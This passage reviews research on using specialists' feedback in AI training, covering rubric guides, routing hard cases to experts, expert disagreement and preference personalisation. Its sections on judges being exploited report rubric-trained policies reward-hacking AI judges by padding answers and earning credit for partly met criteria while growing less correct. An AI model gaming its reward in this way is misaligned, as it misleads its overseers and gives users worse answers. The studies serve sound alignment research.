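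OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, for three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. Each guide describes how to recognize a relevant conversation and what good and bad answers look like. For example, the model should respond to delusions with empathy without affirming the false belief. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then used the guides to train the model and measure the results. OpenAI does not say whether a judge scored training answers against the guides, as in rubric training, or whether the guides only shaped the examples.

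OpenAI's automated tests measure the share of answers that comply with the guides. The last column converts this into a fall in non-compliant answers, which is easier to compare with the clinicians' ratings.

| Area | Answers clinicians rated | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians | Automated compliance, before and after | Fall in non-compliant answers, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
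| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The clinicians measured a smaller improvement in every area than the automated tests did, but the two sets of figures have different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the two versions of GPT-5 to 15 August and 3 October 2025. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so some would probably object even to a very good answer.

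Still, a gap like this is to be expected when the same written guide shapes both the training and the automated test. A model can learn to satisfy the guide more fully than it satisfies clinicians, who may notice problems the guide leaves out. The clinicians' ratings are therefore better evidence that the answers improved. They do not show how much of the improvement came from the written guides, because clinicians also supplied ideal answers and OpenAI did not test the contributions separately.

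### Writing a rule for the decisive step

Specialists could also write instructions for the model to read while it works, which requires no training. *SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. Most steps in a failed attempt may be harmless, so an expert who reads the whole record wastes time on them. SynAct looks for the step that decided the outcome.

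The agent attempts each task eight times. The program finds points where several attempts were in the same situation but took different actions, and calculates how much the action reveals about the final result:

$$I(A;O)=H(O)-H(O\mid A)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and $H(O\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose four attempts search one database table and four search another. If the first four all end with one answer and the other four all end with a different one, the choice of table provides 1 bit of information about the outcome. If all eight end with the same answer, the choice provides 0 bits, and an expert's advice on which table to search would probably not change the answer. The calculation does not use the correct answer, so it works even when every attempt fails.

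The expert sees the highest-scoring decisions together and writes a rule of two to four lines, along with a description of the mistake it should prevent. When a later attempt fails and shows that mistake, the agent retries with the rule in its instructions. The team tested four models on four kinds of task, including database queries and shell commands. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round and 11.7 points at the best of ten rounds. The second figure is probably too high, because the team picked the best round after seeing the test results.

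SynAct also depends on knowing when an attempt has failed. The benchmarks check this automatically, but the work that most needs specialists usually has no such check. When the team applied the rule to every attempt in the database tests, it turned 32 to 36 successes into failures. In the final version of the experiment, choosing decisions by how informative they were gave about the same gain after one round as choosing them at random, so most of the benefit seems to come from the written rule.

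In all these tests the "expert" was another model, Claude Opus, which could read dozens of records at once and summarise them in one reply. The experiment does not show whether a human specialist would write an equally useful rule, or how many hours writing it would take.

### Sending experts to the disagreements

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used human experts in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. Two education specialists had written a guide for labelling 29 types of action by tutors in mathematics lessons and spent six months revising it. The researchers went back to the first version and tried to improve it faster.

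Six models from different companies used the early guide to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. Where the models chose different labels, the guide was probably unclear. The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the six votes, scaled from 0 when all agree to 1 when all differ. A three-to-three split scores 0.39. They then compared ways for the specialists to help a model rewrite the guide. Six models labelled 4,032 other remarks with each version, and the table shows how often their combined label matched the specialists' label.

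| Version of the guide | Time per specialist | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| A model's revision, without specialists | none | 53.1% |
| Specialists edit the model's revision | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Specialists answer the model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Specialists label disputed cases and explain why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Specialists' own revision over six months | about 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

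The guide improved most when specialists each labelled and explained 60 disputed cases. The model could not improve the guide alone, probably because it could not know how the specialists would decide those cases. Having specialists edit the model's proposals took the least time but barely improved the guide.

The comparison with six months of work overstates the faster method's advantage, though. Both specialists had already finished the long revision, so their three hours of work drew on what they had learned from it. They also did the explaining task last, after practice with the other two. Newcomers to the data might need much longer to give equally clear reasons. The method also misses mistakes that all the models share.

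He and colleagues used the guide to label data, not to train a policy, but their result is relevant to rubric training because an AI judge there also has to apply a standard someone else wrote. Specialists may help more by explaining hard cases than by drafting or correcting the standard themselves.

### How policies exploit the judge

The main objection to written standards is that a policy may learn to satisfy the wording without giving better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this form of reward hacking by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific prompts with two judges. The weaker judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the stronger was GPT-OSS-120B. They also used three leading models from different companies as a reference panel, which they kept out of training.

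Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The judges also credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. A specialist could make some of these mistakes less likely by writing one requirement per criterion and stating exactly what the answer must contain.

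Training with the weaker judge also eventually damaged the policy. On HealthBench, performance peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weaker judge's scores kept rising. The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require people or a better judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, the policy has stopped learning from the rubric. In every run, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the performance peak.

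### Correct grades, worse answers

A better judge does not solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained using the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

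The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The policy therefore learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

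*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found an even larger decline and a different cause. After rubric training, a four-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the person asking, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

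The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision by earning easier points, as the thorough bicarbonate answer did. A test on the untrained model's answers supports this explanation. Mentioning one more rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

### How far the repairs work

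ProRubric, the proposed fix, has a model sort the criteria into two to five groups based on stages of care. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group, and each group also includes a failure that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent treatment. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric had one group for treatment (the dose, the reason for partial correction and the warning) and another for the calculation. The brief answer would still score 0.49, while the thorough answer with the wrong dose would fall from 0.81 to 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. The thorough answer would still score slightly higher because the wrong dose loses it only the treatment group's weight.

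The medical experiments show a similar partial recovery. "Right decision" is the score on the separate physicians' criteria.

| Training reward | Right decision | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
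| One mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. Giving one mark for the whole rubric, which Gunjal and colleagues had already tried, worked about as well and is simpler, although ProRubric was clearly better in science. A stronger KL penalty restored the lost points only by preventing the model from learning. Fine-tuning the model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics scored highest on the physicians' criteria, at 66.3. It also raised the HealthBench score about as much as ProRubric did, but it lowered scores on a graduate-level science test at both model sizes. Imitation came last in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, so its success may depend on the quality of the examples.

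Grouping helped without changing the wording, so the weighted sum caused part of the decline. More than half of the decline remained after grouping, and what the rubrics leave out may explain much of the remainder. Both studies rely on AI judges, though, and no clinicians compared the trained and untrained models' answers. In science, one judge working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, while another preferred it in 90%. The decline in medicine is better supported, because judges in both studies found it.

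Both studies trained on automatically generated rubrics, so they do not show that specialists' rubrics would fail as badly. HealthBench's physicians put 22.5% of the weight on correctness and things to avoid, well over twice the share in the generated rubrics. Models seem poor at writing such criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written warnings about likely mistakes, the trained policy's score did not change. They suggest that anticipating such mistakes often takes human expertise. Specialists may therefore use their time best by writing down what an answer must never do and which decision matters most, while a model lists the facts to include.

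Writing a standard once is probably not enough, because even a careful specialist cannot foresee everything a policy will learn to do. At seven minutes each, a specialist could read 100 of the trained policy's answers in less than 12 hours, and would probably notice a habit as obvious as writing 11,000-character replies about a baby's fever. The specialist could then add a criterion against it before the next round of training.

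## When can AI labels stand in for specialists, and what if specialists disagree?

An AI judge that checks answers against a specialist's written standard can also compare answers directly, at very little cost. A developer could have the judge label most comparisons and send specialists only the ones it is likely to get wrong, which is called *routing*. Routing works only if the system can identify those comparisons and specialists can label them correctly, and neither is guaranteed.

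### Sending specialists the hard cases

Suppose four-fifths of the comparisons are easy and one-fifth are hard. An AI judge picks the better answer in 85% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, and specialists pick it in 90% of each.

| Who labels what | Calculation | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge labels everything | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 | 80% |
| Specialists label a random fifth | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 | 82% |
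| Specialists label the hard fifth | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.90 | 86% |
| Specialists label everything | 0.90 | 90% |

A specialist raises the chance of a correct label by 30 percentage points on a hard case but only 5 on an easy one, so sending specialists the hard fifth of cases improves accuracy three times as much as sending them a random fifth. Hard cases probably take longer, but easy cases would be a better use of specialists' time only if hard ones took more than six times as long.

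In practice the system has to guess which cases are hard, perhaps from how often several judges disagree. If only half the cases it sends to specialists are actually hard, the share of correct labels falls from 86% to 83.5%.

### Confident errors

Even if every case in the hard fifth goes to a specialist, 14% of the labels in the example are wrong. Specialists' mistakes account for 2 percentage points, and the other 12 come from the judge's mistakes on easy cases, which no specialist sees. If a judge always picks the thorough answer with the wrong dose, asking it again gives the same result, and other models with the same bias will pick that answer too.

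Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found this problem with mathematics questions. Their labels are correct final answers, which let a program grade every attempt at a question. Without a label, the system treats the most common answer among the model's attempts as correct. Models trained only on these majority votes improved at first and then got worse, because a wrong answer that won the vote was rewarded, became more common and won again.

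Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in seven of eight attempts and the right answer in the other. Training on the majority answer then makes the right answer less likely, so this question badly needs a label. But a rule that selects the questions with the most divided answers would choose a question with eight different answers (an entropy of 3 bits) over this one (only 0.54 bits).

The experiment allowed true answers for 20% of the questions. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for models of three sizes.

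| Source of the answers used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with true answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Votes, with true answers for the most divided 20% | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

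Obtaining true answers for the questions with the most divided votes was no better overall than obtaining them for random questions, and neither clearly beat using no true answers. CARE, Wang and colleagues' method, closed 55% to 88% of the gap between votes and full labelling. It trains two small classifiers on the true answers already obtained. The first estimates whether a majority vote is right, and CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable. For the remaining questions, the second estimates how much the true answer would change the training signal. CARE obtains true answers for the questions where the estimated change is largest and discards the rest.

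Discarding questions seems to matter a lot. The simpler selection rules did better when the researchers trained only on the true answers and left out the AI votes, so a large supply of poor AI labels was worse than none. CARE can also learn to spot a confident error, but only if true answers have already revealed similar ones. The true answers came from an existing dataset, but much specialist work has no single final answer to look up.

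The random sample suggested earlier is another way to find confident errors. It needs about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a mistake that affects 1% of labels. At seven minutes per case, that takes 35 hours, which is manageable for a large project but hard for a small one.

### Recovering human labels with 6% of the work

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested routing on ordinary comparisons. Their method works in rounds:

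1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. A program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports the label each one received.
3. Where the reward model contradicts a label most strongly, the program reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. People label the next pairs in the ranking, where the reward model is still at odds with the label but less sure.
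5. A new reward model trains on the people's labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels with the strongest support. The program leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between.

The ranking helps because a reward model mostly learns patterns that hold across many labels, so a label that breaks the pattern is suspect. For the same reason, the ranking will miss a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always favours longer answers, the reward model learns to favour them too, and its predictions match the wrong labels.

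One test used Anthropic's public dataset of 161,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. After people labelled 6% of the pairs (about 9,700), the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. The same number of labels on randomly chosen pairs added only about one percentage point. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the labels. Correcting 6% of the labels cannot by itself raise accuracy by 15 points, so most of the gain must come from the reward model applying people's corrections to similar pairs.

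How the method used the human labels mattered as much as how it chose them. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy after five rounds was 75.7% with no human labels. Adding human labels without giving them extra weight or removing the doubtful pairs resulted in 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%. A few thousand human labels can apparently have almost no effect if they are just mixed in with far more AI labels.

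The 6% figure is probably too optimistic, though, because the experiment collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on existing human labels, then reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions (25% of the first dataset and 20% of the second). They used the resulting labels both as the human answers and as the correct ones. Labels that already fit one reward model are easier for another to recover than people's original labels. These original labels also came from ordinary annotators, so the experiment is weak evidence about specialists.

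### Using people's labels to guide the judge

Specialists' labels can also serve as examples for the AI judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 26 million comparisons this way. They first tested a reward model on pairs that people had labelled carefully. For each pair the model got wrong, a program found eight similar unlabelled pairs. When the model was right, the program found fewer pairs the more confident the model was. Several AI judges then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

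In the first of eight rounds, letting AI judges filter the new data without human examples raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over unguided AI labelling, so guidance recovered only part of the benefit of human work.

Annotators also needed help to raise the score by much. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, it rose from 71.0 to 71.4, a smaller change than the differences the researchers had already found between their test datasets. It reached 72.1 when annotators also received a description of what a good answer to that prompt should do, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and other AI models to check facts and run code. Checking takes longer than reading, so these scores overstate the gain per hour.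 Even so, a specialist with a few minutes for each case may achieve more if a model has already gathered the relevant facts.

The final reward model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. But most of the 26 million pairs came from a later stage that involved no people. There, the program kept an existing label whenever the label matched the current reward model's prediction, so any error the two shared would stay in the data.

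### A few hundred expert labels for adverts

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trained small models to recognise adverts that break its rules, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large number of adverts. A program then groups similar adverts and looks for pairs that are nearly alike but have different labels. Experts judge those pairs, the model trains on some of their labels, and the process repeats.

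The post measures agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater chose independently while keeping the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows how well the larger of two models, with 3.25 billion parameters, agreed with the experts.

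| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on about 100,000 crowdworkers' labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Model trained on 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about equally well with either kind of data. Even for the larger model, the number of training examples fell by a factor of 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in Google's own products, for which the post gives no results. Experts also labelled about 150 to 250 examples for testing, with two experts rating each one. If two experts rated every training example too, they made roughly 800 judgements for the harder task and 1,300 for the simpler one, which is still only about 1% of the number the crowdworkers made.

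The experiment changed several things at once. The expert labels were more accurate, since crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41. The experts also labelled borderline adverts, and about 40% of their examples were violations, compared with 5% of the crowdworkers'. The test adverts were selected the same way as the experts' examples, which may also have favoured the model trained on similar adverts.

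Choosing which examples to label matters especially here because violations are rare. Fewer than 1% of adverts are clickbait, so experts who labelled 450 random adverts would see about four examples of it. RLHF comparisons don't have this problem because raters make a choice for every pair. A 200-fold saving is therefore unlikely in a medical project, except perhaps in a search for rare dangerous answers.

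Krause and Chang add that expert labels are reliably better than crowdworkers' labels only when the experts agree with one another at a kappa above about 0.8, which is hard to reach in some professions.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

The routing example assumed that specialists are right 90% of the time, and therefore that each case has a right label. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree well enough to support that assumption. Four language models answered invented messages about mental health problems of varying severity. Three certified psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then independently rated all 360 answers on eight qualities, each on a five-point scale.

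The researchers measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. All eight qualities were poor, ranging from 0.087 to 0.295. If one psychiatrist's ratings have reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ psychiatrists' ratings has reliability

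$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The last column of the table gives this formula's estimate of how many similar psychiatrists would have to rate each answer for their average to reach 0.75.

| Quality | One psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the AI's limits clear | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
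| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |

Disagreement was among the widest on answers about suicide and self-harm. Ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 points for self-harm. The average difference was very slightly higher for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, although the paper's summary says disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Disagreement was lowest on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.46 points.

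Interviews afterwards suggested that the psychiatrists applied different standards. The first checked first whether an answer could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure. The third stressed cultural context. The first and third also differed on what counted as making the AI's limits clear. The third gave high marks only if the answer stated that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the answers a 2. The first was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that the first gave a 4, the third gave 163 a 2.

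The low reliability makes the disagreement look larger than it was. If two psychiatrists rate an answer 4 and the third rates it 3, their ratings lie 0.44 points from the mean on average, close to the figure for ADHD. Much of the disagreement was therefore about one point on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation is also low when the answers are all of similar quality, because raters have little real difference to detect.

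Asking psychiatrists to compare answers instead of rating them would remove part of the problem. If one psychiatrist is always stricter than another by the same amount, both will still prefer the same answer. They would still disagree when one answer is warmer and the other has clearer warnings, because they rank those qualities differently. The study used only ratings, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

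The claim that each psychiatrist followed a coherent philosophy also needs more support. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would be if repeated. The paper also first describes 5 as the best score on its harm scales, but later says high scores mean more harm. The third psychiatrist's average harm scores, which were above 4.7, could therefore mean either great concern or almost none. With only three raters, the study shows that trained specialists can disagree this much, but not how common such disagreement is.

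### What percentage agreement can hide

The 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians, mentioned earlier, isn't adjusted for how often they would have agreed by chance, so it may not be as much better as it looks.

Suppose two clinicians each decide whether answers are acceptable, and they agree on 74% of them. If both accept 80% of answers, they would agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ even if their choices were unrelated. Kappa is then $(0.74-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.19$. The same 74% can correspond to very different levels of reliability:

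| Share of answers each clinician accepts | Agreement by chance | Kappa when they agree on 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.19 |
| 85% | 74.5% | −0.02 |

OpenAI's percentages could therefore reflect moderate reliability or almost none, depending on how many answers the clinicians accepted. They can't be compared directly with the psychiatrists' figures, which are based on five-point scales and use a different statistic.

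Disagreement also weakens the argument for routing, because the examples that are hard for an AI judge may be hard for specialists too. If specialists are right on only 75% of the hardest fifth instead of 90%, routing gets 83% of all labels right instead of 86%. If they are right on only 60%, they do no better than the judge on those examples. When two competent psychiatrists want different things from an answer, it isn't clear what a correct label would be.

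### Why a smaller panel matters more

Methods that save labels can make this problem worse. With a tenfold gain in data efficiency, five specialists could replace the fifty in the earlier budget. Each would then supply 20% of the labels instead of 2%, so one person's unusual standard would have ten times the influence. Methods like RLTHF increase that influence further by counting each human label several times.

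A small panel is also more likely to misrepresent the profession. Suppose 70% of psychiatrists would put safety first when two answers conflict, and 30% would put engagement first. The chance that most members of a randomly chosen panel hold the minority view is about 0.1% for a panel of fifty and 16% for a panel of five. The five might all agree, so measuring their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem.

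A developer could avoid much of this by keeping all fifty specialists and asking each for a tenth as many labels. Recruiting and training fifty people costs more than recruiting and training five, but the total labelling time would be the same. The extra cost seems worthwhile when a profession is known to be divided on a question.

### Averaging, weighting or keeping the disagreement

Averaging is the usual response when raters disagree, and it works well for careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Jafari and colleagues object that an average of conflicting standards may match no psychiatrist's own judgement. With comparisons, the policy may instead follow the majority nearly every time, as in the earlier example of short and detailed answers, and the developer may not realise they have chosen a side.

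Another response is to give reliable people's labels more weight. The methods for choosing a rater described earlier had to know in advance who was reliable. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate it during training, using only the labels and a record of who gave each one. For a question with $K$ possible labels, REALM assumes that person $i$ gives label $y$ with probability

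$$P(y\mid i)=\beta_i\,P_\theta(y)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

$P_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model gives to that label, and $\beta_i$ is the person's reliability. At $\beta_i=1$ the person's labels follow the model's probabilities, and at $\beta_i=0$ the person is guessing. Training adjusts the model and everyone's reliability together, so people whose labels rarely fit the pattern in the rest of the data gradually lose influence. For example, if there are four options and the model gives the person's chosen label a probability of 0.2, that label affects the model about eleven times as strongly at a reliability of 0.9 as at 0.1.

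The researchers tested REALM on real crowdworkers' labels for tasks such as spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. They combined the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% when every label counted equally. On three datasets with these mixed groups, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. Majority voting sometimes did worse than using every label separately, because unreliable workers outvoted reliable ones. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

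Specialists are more like the trained raters in the fourth dataset. REALM also has trouble when there are only two options, as in a comparison. In one two-choice test, it gave a person who was right 90% of the time an estimated reliability of 0.28, although it still ranked that person above the others. The method also needs a fixed list of labels. The largest model in the experiments had only 780 million parameters.

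The deeper problem is that REALM treats disagreement as error. If two psychiatrists share one standard and a third applies another, the third will look unreliable, however carefully they work. So would a lone lawyer who noticed a flaw that several lay raters missed. In the main simulations, REALM did recover the labels of one good annotator outnumbered by two poor ones. But the poor annotators' mistakes were mostly scattered across different wrong answers, which made them easier to recognise as mistakes.

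Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement in the data. Specialists would state their clinical approach before they start rating, and the developer would store it with each rating. The developer can average the ratings for qualities on which specialists agree well enough, and for the others train a model to predict how each group of specialists would judge an answer. When specialists disagree widely, the system can respond more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person.

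Keeping a separate record for each specialist can help the developer find solutions that an average would hide. The first psychiatrist didn't require an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, but the third did. An average score of 3 for making limits clear wouldn't show this difference. Adding one short sentence might satisfy the third without making the answer unacceptable to the first. The second might object if the reminder sounded cold, which the developer could check by asking for a few more comparisons.

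The drawback is that each group needs its own labels. If specialists with three different approaches contribute equally to 1,000 comparisons, a model of each group has only about 333 of its own to learn from, although the models can share what the groups agree on. The developer must also decide which approach the policy should follow. A developer building for a crisis line might reasonably put safety first, knowing why people call. With a general assistant, it is often unclear whether someone is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger, and Jafari and colleagues regard choosing the right approach during a conversation as an unsolved problem.

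## How can a system learn one user's preferences from a few answers?

When two users want different things from a model's responses, the model can give each of them what they want, whereas a developer has to choose between two psychiatrists who disagree. To do this, the model has to work out each user's preferences from very few answers. Those answers carry little information, so the system also has to draw on other people's choices.

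### A few weights instead of a whole model

Most methods assume that people's tastes combine the same few ingredients in different proportions. The system first learns a small set of *base reward functions* from many users' comparisons. A user's personal reward is then a weighted sum of the base functions' scores:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_j(x,y)$ is the score that base function $j$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that user $i$ puts on that score. This is called *reward factorisation*. For a new user, the system keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the $J$ weights.

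Suppose one base function scores brevity and another scores technical detail. A user who likes short answers and mildly dislikes technical ones might have weights of 1 and −0.5. If one answer scores 0.8 higher than another on brevity and 0.4 higher on technical detail, the difference in personal reward is $1\times0.8-0.5\times0.4=0.6$. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 0.65, that the user prefers the first answer. For a user with weights of −1 and 1, the difference is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40.

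Two weights are much easier to estimate than the thousands usually found in a reward model's last layer. In practice, the system learns the base functions from data without anyone naming them in advance, and one function may mix several qualities.

### Finding the bases in a table of choices

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues at MIT and Boston University (2025) worked out the whole procedure, from learning the bases to personalising answers, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their method, PReF, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each comparison. An entry is 1 if the user picked the first answer and 0 if they picked the second.

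If users combine a few ingredients, a few patterns should explain most of the table. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra technique, finds these patterns by approximating the table as the product of two smaller ones. One holds $J$ weights for each user, and the other holds $J$ values for each comparison. A table of 84 users and 100 comparisons has 8,400 entries, but with eight bases ($J = 8$) the two smaller tables have only 1,472 in total.

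The SVD result is only a starting point, because SVD treats each yes-or-no choice as if it were a probability and provides values only for comparisons already in the table. PReF therefore trains a neural network to predict those values from the text of the prompt and answers. It then adjusts the network and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

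Starting training from random weights instead of the SVD made results vary much more between runs, especially for new users. The weights and base functions multiply each other, so training can settle on many different poor combinations. The predictions also stay the same if every base function doubles and every weight halves, so PReF penalizes large weights to keep the scale stable.

### Choosing the questions

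To estimate a new user's weights, PReF asks for comparisons one at a time. General selection rules look for gaps in what a reward model knows, but here the only unknowns are a few weights. PReF picks the comparison with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d},\qquad H=\beta I+\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,d_s d_s^{\top}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two answers' base scores. The matrix $H$ adds up what each earlier answer $s$ revealed about the weights, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights.

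With the two bases from the example and $\beta=0.1$, $H$ starts at 0.1 for both brevity and technical detail. The user then answers four questions, each comparing two responses that differ only by one unit of brevity, and is about equally likely to choose either response each time. Each answer adds 0.25, so $H$ rises to 1.1 for brevity and stays at 0.1 for technical detail. Another question about a one-unit difference in brevity would have an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{1.1}=0.95$, compared with $1/\sqrt{0.1}=3.2$ for the same difference in technical detail, so PReF asks about technical detail next. In a test with role-played users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

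### Steering the answers

Once PReF has the weights, it personalises the model's answers without retraining the model. In the simplest method, the model writes many answers and the user sees the one with the highest personal reward. Another method adjusts the probabilities of words as the model writes, favouring text that is likely to lead to a high reward. Both need more computing for each answer, but the developer stores only a handful of numbers per user instead of a separate model.

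Shenfeld and colleagues first tested PReF on 84 artificial users. Each user had two traits, such as liking concise and formal responses, and GPT-4o chose responses on the user's behalf. They compared PReF with VPL and PAL, two other methods that learn from a new user's answers. VPL turns those answers into a hidden code for the user, while PAL assigns each user an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it.

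| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper describes these figures as win rates in one place and as a measure of prediction in another. With five answers, PReF was no better than VPL, but it gained more from additional answers. A reward model trained from scratch on a single user's choices needed more than 500 answers. At a minute per answer, that would take the user over eight hours, while the 10 to 20 answers PReF needs would take 10 to 20 minutes.

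### The test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and used them to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version. The volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes.

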